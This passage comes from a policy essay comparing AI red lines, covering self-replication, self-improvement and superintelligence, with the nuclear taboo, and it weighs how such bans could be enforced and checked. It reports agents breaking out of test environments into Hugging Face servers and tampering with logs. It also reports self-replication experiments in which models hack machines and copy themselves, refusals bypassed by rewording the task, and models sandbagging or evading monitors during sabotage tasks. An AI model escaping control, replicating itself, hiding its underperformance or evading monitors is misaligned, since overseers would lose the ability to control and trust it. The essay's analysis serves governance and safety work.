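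But some of the conduct that worries campaigners can be described without metaphor. In Sinha's own sober account of one incident, AI agents under evaluation got past the barriers around their test environment, used leaked credentials to enter the servers of the AI company Hugging Face and tampered with logs. Legislators could forbid developers to let their systems do those things without deciding whether software has a mind. Sinha's argument is therefore much stronger against a ban on "superintelligence" than against a ban on breaking into other people's computers.

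### Who would enforce a ban

To stop every country from building superintelligence, someone would need the power to inspect data centres, cut off chip supplies and punish governments. Whoever held that power could use it to steal trade secrets, cripple a competitor or quietly exempt their own project. This risk gives some force to Kratsios's complaint about "centralized control", even for people who do not share his enthusiasm for the AI race. Dean Ball has a closely related fear of an official superintelligence project run by governments.

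Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty think this has already happened with nuclear weapons. The treaty allowed five states to keep their weapons pending disarmament, and more than half a century later they still have them. India never joined. In 1998, the year of its second round of nuclear tests, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh attacked the arrangement in an essay called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*.

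The same division could easily arise with AI. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI, and see this as a chance for them to decide which controls to place on advanced systems. The governments of Brazil or Kenya might see it differently. If the two powers agreed to restrict who may buy chips, countries with few today would stay behind.

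Not every treaty would preserve the existing order among countries. Limits on chip sales would, but a common ceiling on capability would let poorer countries catch up, which worries the US government. A serious attempt at enforcement would probably combine the two, and could draw objections from rich and poor countries alike.

Miotti's treaty would at least avoid the formal inequality of the nuclear treaty, since no country would be allowed a superintelligent system. The Beijing scientists' plan would divide power between national regulators and international auditors. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent. Domestic governance would need no global enforcer, but it would bind only the countries willing to adopt it.

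Advocates can fairly add that power over AI is already concentrated. Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy is helpful here because a few company heads now make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. Most Americans are uncomfortable with one person having sole authority over nuclear weapons, and some members of Congress want more than one person to decide on any first use. An AI inspectorate could also divide its powers. Countries would be unequal without a treaty, too. CSIS describes a US ambition to make American AI the global benchmark, with partners building their "sovereign" systems on American infrastructure.

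The nuclear taboo has held without a global enforcer, but a breach of it would be much easier to notice than a breach of most AI red lines. Even if an inspectorate caught the United States or China crossing a red line, it would have trouble responding. Both countries can veto penalties in the UN Security Council, so an enforcer that relied on the Council could punish Brazil or Kenya but not the two countries most likely to build a prohibited system.

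## Whether outsiders can tell that a line has been crossed

If an army used a nuclear weapon, the world would know within hours, and other governments could respond without first arguing about whether it had happened. The Beijing statement's limit on autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself without explicit human approval and assistance, has the best chance of the statement's limits of working the same way.

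The nearest equivalent of a nuclear explosion would be an AI system running on a stranger's computer after copying itself there without anyone telling it to. The published evidence falls well short of that. It comes from experiments, and in most of them researchers told the system to copy itself and controlled both the computer it started on and the one it copied itself to.

### What counts as a copy

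An AI agent consists mainly of a model and a harness. The model is a set of files containing billions of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training. The harness is an ordinary program that lets the model run commands and use other software. To replicate, the agent has to get access to a suitable computer, usually one with specialised AI chips. It then has to copy the files there and run them, and the copy has to keep running even if people try to shut it down.

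People copy AI models onto new machines every day. A company that serves millions of users runs the same model on many machines at once, and anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its files. An observer who saw a model arrive on a new machine would therefore learn very little. The copying is a breach only if no person approved it, and the machine may hold no record of whether anyone did.

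Researchers also disagree about whether a copy must reach another machine to count as self-replication. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, counts copying a file on the same computer, although it treats copying to a neighbouring machine as harder and riskier. Eight frontier models attempted its tasks and succeeded on 65 per cent of the combinations of model and task, but none got past the second level of difficulty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the system to put a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision. Most of the trials behind the best-known claim that AI has crossed the line would not meet that definition.

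### The Fudan announcement

In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that AI systems had crossed the red line on self-replication (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They gave two open-weight models a software harness, told them to replicate themselves on the local device, and did not intervene. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B produced a live, separate copy in nine of ten trials, and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B did so in five of ten. Neither model refused. Some of the failures were clumsy mistakes. In one, the system had trouble starting the copy and shut down its own model instead.

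A larger study in March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 systems ten times each and found that 11 could replicate themselves. The smallest of these had 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate tended to rise with size, from 10 per cent at 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent at 123 billion.

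OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already tested stronger models and reported little risk. The companies had mostly tested separate skills that replication requires, while the Fudan group tested the whole task but used a target computer that the models could already reach. The group also modified the harness to make the models plan further ahead. So a weaker model could succeed at one version of replication while stronger models failed parts of another.

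It is unclear whether the Fudan systems breached the Beijing line, which requires both human approval and assistance when a system copies itself. The researchers explicitly approved the copying by telling each system to do it, but they gave no help during the trials. On a strict reading, that is a breach. Most people would probably consider it harmless, since anyone could already download both models in the first study and the copies ran on the researchers' own equipment. Outsiders learned of it only because the group published a paper arguing that the trials had crossed a line.

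### Partial scores

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. RepliBench divides replication into four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and persisting there. The tasks are simplified versions of what a system would have to do in the real world, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider.

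The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60 per cent. The leading models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and stay there. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed outside a controlled environment.

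The scores give a regulator no basis for choosing where to draw a line between 5 and 60 per cent. An average of 60 per cent can also reflect very different chances of completing a copy. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). A model that scored 80 per cent on three stages and zero on the fourth would have the same average but would never complete a copy.

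The number of attempts matters just as much. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, note that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, where the score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model needs only about a 6.7 per cent chance of success per attempt to score 50 per cent, because 1 − 0.933¹⁰ is roughly 0.5. Such a model would fail a test of reliability, but it could still be a concern if it can keep trying until something works.

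This makes it less surprising that experts have read the evidence in opposite ways. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that might help an AI system escape human control. Three of its authors separately judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, covered all of it, and had results that would hold in real use. For replication, they assessed the larger Fudan study and the RepliBench paper and gave them identical quality ratings. They counted Fudan's as weak evidence that AI systems could replicate and RepliBench's as weak evidence that they could not, and so called the whole case "speculative". That verdict covers only models available up to mid-2025.

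They also doubt that anyone can responsibly do a fully realistic test. Governments proved that nuclear weapons worked by exploding them in deserts. To get equally good evidence about replication, researchers would have to release a self-copying system onto the internet and see whether it survived.

Air and colleagues point out that OpenAI no longer uses replication to decide on releases, and that in 2026 Anthropic dropped it altogether from its thresholds for stronger safeguards.

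### The results of May 2026

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran experiments that came closer to the event people fear. Earlier systems had started with access to the target computer, but the systems in these experiments had to break into it, copy a model across and start a working replica without human help. The researchers ran more than a thousand trials. The table shows how far five of the models got against the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

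| Model | Model it copied | Gained full control of the target | Copied the files | Produced a working replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 58% | 56% | 33% |

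Each row is based on only 36 to 48 runs, but the rise from 6 to 81 per cent within a year is far too large to be chance. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show why it is hard to draw a line, because the model broke in every time and usually moved the files, but rarely got the replica working. An inspector could report from the same 37 runs that the model always succeeds, usually succeeds or usually fails, depending on which step counts as success.

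The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.6, was also copying a different model rather than itself. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on its own servers, so the researchers had Claude copy the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B. The Beijing line covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, and Qwen3.5-122B is weaker than Opus 4.6. Opus's results therefore look the most alarming but may not breach the line. The 33 per cent result for the small Qwen3.6-27B is much more relevant because that model did copy itself.

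Refusals also make it harder to tell whether a model has crossed a line. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 19 to 7 per cent. Refusals should count as failures under a ban on replicating, but not under a ban on the ability to replicate. The refusals in this experiment were inconsistent, and the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task differently.

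In the most extreme trial, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on one machine. The model broke into a second machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy attacked a third machine, and the next copy attacked a fourth. The machines were on three continents, and the sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it.

The researchers had made the task easy. Each target had one simple weakness and no defences, and they had told the system where to find the weakness. The targets also had the AI chips that a copy needs, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues expect finding suitable machines to be the main obstacle in the real world.

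In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the AI consultant Jeff Watkins said that copying a large model was nothing like spreading a small computer worm, and other experts thought the traffic would look suspicious on a monitored network. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues agree that such transfers leave signs, as does unusual activity on the chips. But companies that work with AI routinely move files of this size. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while in 2024 the security firm Mandiant put the median time for an organisation to detect an intrusion at ten days. A chain that added one machine an hour and never ran out of suitable targets would reach about 240 machines in ten days.

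An investigator who found one of the copies would have to work out who had started the chain. Several of the experts thought criminals were a more likely source than a system acting by itself. A criminal who launched such a program would have given it explicit human approval and assistance, so the program might cause a global emergency without breaching the Beijing line. By contrast, the first use of a nuclear weapon would break the taboo no matter who ordered it.

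Other experiments have looked at whether systems copy themselves without a direct order. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), which covers more than 20 agents, argues that success at copying is not the same as the risk of it. The researchers gave the agents ordinary jobs, such as keeping an online service running while something kept shutting parts of it down. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to replicate under this kind of pressure. But running extra copies is a normal way to keep a service available, and a person who tells an agent to keep the service up "whatever happens" has arguably approved the copies without ever thinking about them. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously by the time of its report.

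### What human approval still excludes

Self-improvement is even harder for outsiders to see, because it happens inside a company as part of ordinary work. At Anthropic, AI already wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that developers approved in May 2026. OpenAI said in September that other models had a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, a first for the company, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

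The Beijing scientists wanted human approval for any self-improvement, but a person can approve work at very different levels of detail. Suppose an AI system writes 480 changes to a company's training software in an eight-hour day, and one engineer approves them all. The engineer has a minute for each, and the records will show 480 explicit human approvals. At another company, a director gives a single approval for a three-month training run in which AI systems write the code, choose the data and grade the results. Both companies could say they had complied.

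The requirement of human assistance is stricter, but only if it means help with the research, because every AI company meets it and always will if buying the chips is enough. If people have to contribute ideas or code, the tasks that Anthropic's staff only supervised in August 2026, about a quarter of its research and development, may already violate the requirement.

On any reading, the wording still prohibits a system from starting to train a successor on its own initiative, or from slipping its own changes into code that an engineer believes to be routine. The scientists perhaps cared about these cases most. Nobody outside the company could see either one happen, and the hidden changes might go unnoticed inside it too.

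For now, outsiders depend largely on what AI companies publish. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks self-improvement as one of three dangerous capabilities. The company's own judgement, which may well be right, was that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached the "High" level of self-improvement, one step below critical.

### Twenty-five researchers on red lines

Some of the people who build AI systems have thought about where a limit could be set. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, speaking with each for 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits and other companies.

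Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet they were divided over red lines, and even supporters saw serious problems. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that, if crossed, "should trigger a big response by AI developers or governments". This definition is closer to a threshold than to a categorical prohibition, so some of the doubts might have been even stronger about an absolute ban. Where relevant, the interviewers also asked about the Beijing wording.

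A researcher at a frontier company objected that getting people to prove they were following the rules would be "a nightmare," and others expected enforcement to require unjustifiable surveillance. Another objection was that governments could set a limit too early, blocking useful work for nothing, or too late for it to help. One participant expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

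The best counterargument came from a former frontier-company researcher, who called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule makes mistakes that a wise official would avoid, but a rule that everyone understands leaves officials less room to give in to pressure or persuasion.

A limit that is easy to check tends to miss what people fear, as the milestones suggested by participants illustrate. One participant would have been impressed by a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error, which an inspector could test in an afternoon. Others would have looked for AI that made researchers ten times as productive, or for companies no longer needing researchers. These last two milestones are much closer to an intelligence explosion, but they are hard to measure, and by the time companies need no researchers it may be too late to act.

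Suppose governments had agreed in 2025 that AI must not write more than half of a company's code. Anthropic would have crossed that line by May 2026, when its staff still directed most of the research. The rule would have prompted alarm about something that was not, or not yet, the danger. A company could also have evaded it easily by having people type routine code to keep AI's share at 49 per cent while AI systems chose the experiments and designed the next model.

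A rule against "runaway self-improvement" would avoid both mistakes, but inspectors might disagree about when a company had broken it. One researcher at a frontier company objected to the "all or nothing view" that the process is absent until somebody gets it working. It seemed much more gradual to this researcher.

The study is better evidence of what reasons people have than of how many people share them. The interviewers invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations. One author alone developed the categories for the answers, and the team used Claude to classify some of the participants' positions. The interviews also predate the rapid automation of 2026, which may have changed some minds in either direction.

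Almost all the participants favoured transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits, often without the interviewer raising the subject. They wanted companies to report how far they had automated their research and what models they were using internally. Such reporting would matter more if companies stopped selling their best systems. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only four expected a public release.

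### What an inspector could establish

Tests of a model are the most direct evidence an inspector could get, but they are much better at proving a breach than at ruling one out. One successful test shows that a system can replicate itself, but repeated failures might show only that the testers used a poor harness or gave up too early, as the Fudan results suggest.

An inspector who relied on test scores would also have to trust that the model had performed as well as it could, because a model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, though a few detected that they were being tested and behaved differently. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade the company's monitors,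 it could sandbag without detection and could sometimes evade the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI's other tests found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions.

The problem is worse for the Beijing scientists' plan than for an ordinary safety check, because they wanted developers to demonstrate that a system would not cross the lines. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Nuclear regulators can ask for such a demonstration because engineers can list in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues that nobody can yet make such a list for general-purpose AI, which operates in open-ended environments and can fail in ways that hide the error.

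Audits could reveal things that no test of a finished model would. An inspector with access to a company's records could see who had approved a training run, what AI agents were allowed to do during it, and whether copies of a model had gone anywhere unexpected. Interviews with staff could show whether the people giving approval understood what they were approving. Audits would make it much harder for a company to conceal an alteration that its staff knew about, though they would not catch one that nobody there had noticed.

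Versions of outside inspection already exist. In March 2026 METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and then a revised one, and METR reviewed both. In May METR published a similar review of Anthropic's argument about automated research. The most ambitious attempt was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions from the public version. This is encouraging because it suggests that a company can protect its secrets and still let the public see most of what matters. But all four companies took part voluntarily, and an international inspectorate would be most needed where a company or country did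 not want it.

Monitoring computing power would need less cooperation. Governments could compare the chips a company had bought with the training runs it had registered, which might expose a large unregistered run. But counting chips cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, or whether a person approved the work. It also would not reveal improvements from better algorithms on the same hardware.

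Monitoring for enormous training runs would be nearly useless for detecting replication. The Qwen model that copied itself across three continents needs only one AI chip, which anyone can rent for a dollar or two an hour.

Even very good access may not be enough to tell whether a line on self-improvement has been crossed. METR had Anthropic's confidential figures when it reviewed the August 2026 risk report, but still could not confirm whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. More documents would probably not have resolved this, because the doubt was about how to measure progress, not about anything the company had withheld. An international inspector would have to make the same measurement, probably with less help from the company, before any government could say that a rival had broken its word.

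## What sustained the nuclear taboo and what AI red lines lack

A visible breach does not create a taboo by itself. The whole world soon learned that the United States had bombed Hiroshima, but about 86 per cent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the bombing. At first only pacifists, a few church leaders and some atomic scientists protested. Revulsion spread later because people worked to spread it, often against the American government's wishes.

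### How the taboo formed

Tannenwald explains that American officials had two recent precedents for the atomic bomb. Air forces had bombed cities throughout the Second World War, and the US Air Force expected to drop atomic bombs on enemy cities in the same way. But armies had used poison gas heavily in the First World War and then largely refrained from using it in the Second. In June 1945, a group of atomic scientists suggested that public opinion might reject the bomb as it had rejected gas. Officials came to fear the comparison with gas, and the War Department ran a publicity campaign to play down radiation sickness in Japan.

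President Truman did more to set the bomb apart than his reputation suggests. The day after the attack on Nagasaki, he halted further atomic bombing, telling his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he gave custody of the weapons to a civilian commission rather than the armed forces. Two years later a United Nations commission put atomic weapons in a new category, "weapons of mass destruction", along with chemical, biological and radioactive ones, so people could now class even a small atomic bomb with nerve gas.

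Cold War rivalry also helped sustain the nuclear taboo. The Soviet Union had larger conventional forces and the United States relied more on nuclear weapons, so a stigma on using them would constrain the Americans more. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched a petition to ban the bomb, and 500 million people signed it while the Soviet Union was building its own bombs. Tannenwald thinks this propaganda was effective partly because Western activists and developing countries already wanted much the same thing.

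A mass antinuclear movement grew after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Fallout alarmed people in a way that Hiroshima had not, because it could reach families who were not at war. Scientists had already found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in milk products. Protesters held marches and sailed boats into the test zones. By the mid-1950s, American polls were beginning to show majorities against using nuclear weapons first.

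The Eisenhower administration tried to reverse the trend. In October 1953 it adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", and in December 1954 NATO endorsed the first use of small nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion. Western governments also kept peace groups under surveillance and suppressed information about radiation. These efforts failed. By May 1957 Dulles conceded that world opinion was not ready, and that the United States would look as ruthless as Germany had if it used the weapons in a local war. A year later Eisenhower remarked that world opinion was more powerful than the new thermonuclear weapons in forcing certain policies on his government. Both men gave way to other people's belief in the taboo without coming to share it.

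Countries without nuclear weapons kept pressing for a taboo, in which they had the greatest interest because they could not threaten to strike back. From 1961 the non-aligned countries used their new majority in the UN General Assembly to pass resolutions equating nuclear use with crimes against humanity. The resolutions were not binding, but nuclear governments had to keep explaining themselves. In 1967 the United States accepted its first legal restriction on using nuclear weapons, as part of an agreement that kept Latin America free of them.

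By Tannenwald's account, the taboo took about fifteen years to prevail over other ways of thinking about the bomb, and luck played a part. Nuclear weapons spread slowly, which gave the taboo time to become established. She writes that it might have developed quite differently, or not at all, if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

She also observes that prohibitions rarely start out absolute. At first they make exceptions harder to justify. In the 1950s American officials regarded battlefield use of nuclear weapons in a limited war as a normal option, and it became nearly unthinkable only later. This is encouraging for the drafters of AI red lines, because qualifiers in a first version can be removed later. But in the nuclear case the qualifiers disappeared because large numbers of people objected to the exceptions.

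### Deterrence, reputation and belief

The simplest rival explanation is fear of retaliation. A government that launches a nuclear weapon at a nuclear power can expect one in return, so it has reason to hold back even if it has no moral objection. This fear probably explains much of the restraint between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

Deterrence explains the earlier years less well. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until August 1949 and a large lead for some time afterwards. It also did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, against enemies that had none. The Soviet Union fought a long war in Afghanistan without using its own. Soviet backing for North Korea and North Vietnam could explain American restraint in those wars, but deterrence does little to explain Soviet restraint in Afghanistan. Tannenwald adds that a tentative taboo had begun to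 emerge before the superpowers reached a nuclear stalemate.

In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul attributes non-use to concern for reputation. A government that used the bomb against a weaker country would look brutal to allies and neutral countries, would teach others that nuclear use was acceptable, and would usually gain little on the battlefield. Each decision to hold back strengthens the expectation that the next government will do the same. American planners were already thinking along these lines in 1950, when they predicted in a National Security Council paper, quoted in Schwartz (2024), that the American public would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union but that more people abroad, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt it was just.

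It is hard to tell from the evidence whether leaders were restrained by concern for reputation or by the taboo. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that if the United States had used nuclear weapons, "we would have worn the mark of Cain for generations". This could be a moral judgement or a prediction about the country's reputation, and is probably both. The two explanations differ most when a government is desperate. A leader who cares only about reputation will use the bomb once survival matters more, but one who holds the taboo may never ask for the option. Israel came close to this situation in 1973. The historian Avner Cohen argues that its leaders were reluctant to use nuclear weapons partly for moral reasons, though they also saw them as a last resort.

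Both accounts may be right about different people. Eisenhower and Dulles calculated what nuclear use would do to their country's standing, but it would have damaged that standing only because millions of other people thought it wrong. Richard Nixon was in a similar position over Vietnam. A taboo can therefore restrain a leader who doesn't believe in it, so long as he depends on people who do. It could likewise restrain AI company executives who don't find a forbidden project repugnant, if their engineers and customers do.

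### How strong the taboo is now

Survey experiments suggest that public opinion, which should be one of the taboo's main supports, is a weak one, at least in the United States. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on a hypothetical al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was working on a nuclear bomb. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike's chance was 90, 70 or 45 per cent, depending on the version a respondent read.

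About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when it was as likely to work as the conventional one, and about half preferred it when it was twice as likely to work. People who found nuclear use unthinkable would have refused it whatever its odds of success. Those who refused mostly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow against America or its allies.

In July 2015 Sagan and Valentino tested a much harsher case, which they published in 2017. A representative sample of Americans read a news story in which Iran had attacked an American warship and Congress had declared war. The president could send troops to Tehran, which would lead to 20,000 American deaths, or try to end the war by bombing an Iranian city. Sagan and Valentino later summarized the results in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* Fifty-six per cent preferred a nuclear strike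 that would kill 100,000 civilians to the invasion. Among people who read that conventional bombs would kill the same number, 67 per cent preferred the bombing.

The difference of 11 percentage points roughly measures how much the word "nuclear" mattered when the deaths were equal. It mattered to some people, but a taboo should have produced a much larger gap. A third group read about a nuclear strike that would kill two million civilians. Most of them no longer preferred the strike to the invasion, but 60 per cent would still have approved if the president had ordered it, according to Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017).

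The researchers also tested a version in which the United States could end the war by letting Iran's supreme leader keep a spiritual role without political power, according to *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017). About 41 per cent of respondents accepted the deal, but 40 per cent still chose to kill 100,000 people with a nuclear weapon. Preble interprets the support for the strike as a hunger for vengeance, because the strike was no longer necessary to save the soldiers.

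Critics objected to how the choice had been set up. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated a key question with variations and concluded that a majority of Americans would probably oppose bombing civilians in real life. The original question had offered only two unappealing options, but they let one group say in their own words what they would do as president, as they explained in *Americans to Trump* (OpenGlobalRights). UMass Amherst reported that asking people to think about law and ethics first made them much less likely to agree to the strike.

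Carpenter and Montgomery's study is a good objection to the claim that Americans do not care about foreign civilians. It is weaker evidence for the nuclear taboo, because they mainly tested the rule against bombing civilians, which also applies to conventional bombs. In addition, a president seeking support for a strike would not begin by asking the public to reflect on ethics.

Sagan and Valentino's 2025 follow-up was closer to a real debate because it gave people arguments for and against nuclear use together. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, counterarguments cancelled the effect of most messages, and moral and legal appeals did little. The warning that American use might encourage others to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies remained effective. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports experiments with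 nearly 3,000 Americans, found that even opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected number of American troop deaths rose.

None of these respondents had to order a nuclear strike, and all of them were American, so the surveys cannot establish what has restrained governments. They are evidence against the idea that public outrage would stop a president determined to use nuclear weapons in wartime. The argument that survived debate is also close to Schelling's. People who see nothing special in one small nuclear strike may still fear that it would lead to more. Campaigners for AI red lines might therefore do better to explain what a first breach would lead to than to rely on moral horror.

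Tannenwald had become gloomier by 2018. In her essay for Tannenwald and Acton's *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*, she accepted that most of the world still believed nuclear weapons should not be used, and that China and India had promised not to use them first. But Russian leaders had talked openly of putting their weapons on alert during the seizure of Crimea in 2014, and President Trump and Kim Jong-un had traded nuclear threats. American planners wanted new warheads that would be easier to use. One bomb under development had explosive yield settings ranging from the equivalent of 300 tons of TNT to 50,000 tons.

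Designers make some nuclear weapons smaller and more accurate partly to spare civilians, but Tannenwald thinks this also makes them more tempting to use first, as opponents said of the neutron bomb. Safety research could weaken support for an absolute AI ban in the same way, because each improvement in controlling a dangerous kind of system makes it less dangerous and gives its developers a better argument for building it.

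### Six supports, one by one

The nuclear taboo has had several kinds of support that a new prohibition may lack. The table gives a rough judgement of which AI red lines have the same support. "Borrowed" means that the memory comes from nuclear, chemical or biological weapons rather than AI.

| Red line | Remembered catastrophe | Record of restraint | Few actors | Fear of retaliation | Distinct act or object | Small gain from crossing |
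|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | Borrowed | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| AI posing as a human | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Borrowed | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Autonomous replication | No | Outside experiments, but short | No | No | Partly | Yes |
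| Recursive self-improvement | No | No | For now | No | No | No |
| Superintelligence | No | Only because nobody can build it yet | For now | Partly | No | Disputed |

The anti-nuclear movement had Hiroshima survivors who could testify and a city that presidents could visit. No AI disaster has a comparable place in public memory. Still, the history of fallout suggests that people can organise against a technology before they experience its worst outcome. In the 1950s, many parents who worried about fallout in milk came to oppose the bomb. Harm to children from chatbots or AI-generated sexual images might have a similar effect, although rules that don't restrict superintelligence could easily satisfy parents angry about those harms.

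Repeated non-use also strengthened the nuclear taboo. For a mixture of reasons, American leaders did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or in the Taiwan crises of the 1950s, and each time they made the next use look more abnormal. Nuclear weapons have now gone unused in war for 81 years. Repetition has the opposite effect in AI research, where every month that companies let AI systems write most of their code makes the practice look more normal. The absence of superintelligence so far doesn't show restraint, because nobody has yet been able to build it, just as nobody could build a nuclear weapon in 1935.

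A rule that every member of a group must keep is more likely to hold when the group is small. Suppose each country or company has a 99 per cent chance of keeping it in a given year, independently of the others. With nine members, the number of nuclear-armed states today, the chance that nobody breaks it is 0.99⁹, or about 91 per cent. With a thousand members, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, so a limit on training them has to hold for a similarly small group, whereas anyone who can download a model and rent a chip has to keep a limit on replication.

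Threats of retaliation work against governments but not against an escaped AI system. Even between governments, threatening to respond in kind does not always deter AI use as it deters nuclear strikes. A country hesitates to launch a nuclear strike because a nuclear response would do it terrible damage. If a country answered autonomous drones with its own, both sides would just be fighting with drones. Releasing a second uncontrolled AI system in response to the first would be reckless. Governments could instead threaten other responses, such as sabotaging a rival's data centres, but they would need to discover the forbidden project in time.

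Nuclear weapons are physically distinct from other weapons, and the UN's 1948 category helped to make that distinction matter. Campaigners who speak of "superintelligence" are trying to do something similar by separating one kind of AI from the useful tools on people's phones. The American government undermines this effort when it calls all AI "super intelligence".

The largest difference may be how much a violator stands to gain. A party that cares only about consequences keeps a rule when *pC* > *G*, where *G* is the gain from breaking it, *C* is the penalty if caught and *p* is the chance of being caught. Nobody could hide a nuclear strike, so *p* is close to 1. Conventional forces could often achieve the same military aim, so *G* was usually modest. If inspectors had only a 10 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden AI project, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the gain.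 Governments that expect superintelligence to decide the balance of power would consider that gain very large.

The red line against autonomous replication is an exception that campaigners could emphasize more. Companies already copy their models whenever they like, so they would lose almost nothing by forbidding models to copy themselves without being asked. The main weakness of this red line is the number of people who would have to comply.

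### Using a weapon and having one

Presidents could respect the nuclear taboo while keeping all their nuclear weapons. This probably helped the taboo survive, since the most powerful governments had to give up little, and the arsenals they kept also sustained the fear of retaliation. Several AI red lines are more demanding. A ban on superintelligent systems, or on systems that can replicate or improve themselves, forbids developers to have the capability at all.

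The nearest nuclear equivalent is disarmament, where the record is poor. The five powers recognised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept their weapons, and South Africa is the only country that built its own and then gave them all up. In 2017, more than 120 countries voted for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country did.

Governments have done better at stopping nuclear weapons from spreading than at disarming. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. A ban on superintelligence would be somewhat like preventing that spread, because nobody would have to dismantle a superintelligent system. A ban on AI-assisted AI research would be much more like disarmament, because companies would have to give up something they already depend on.

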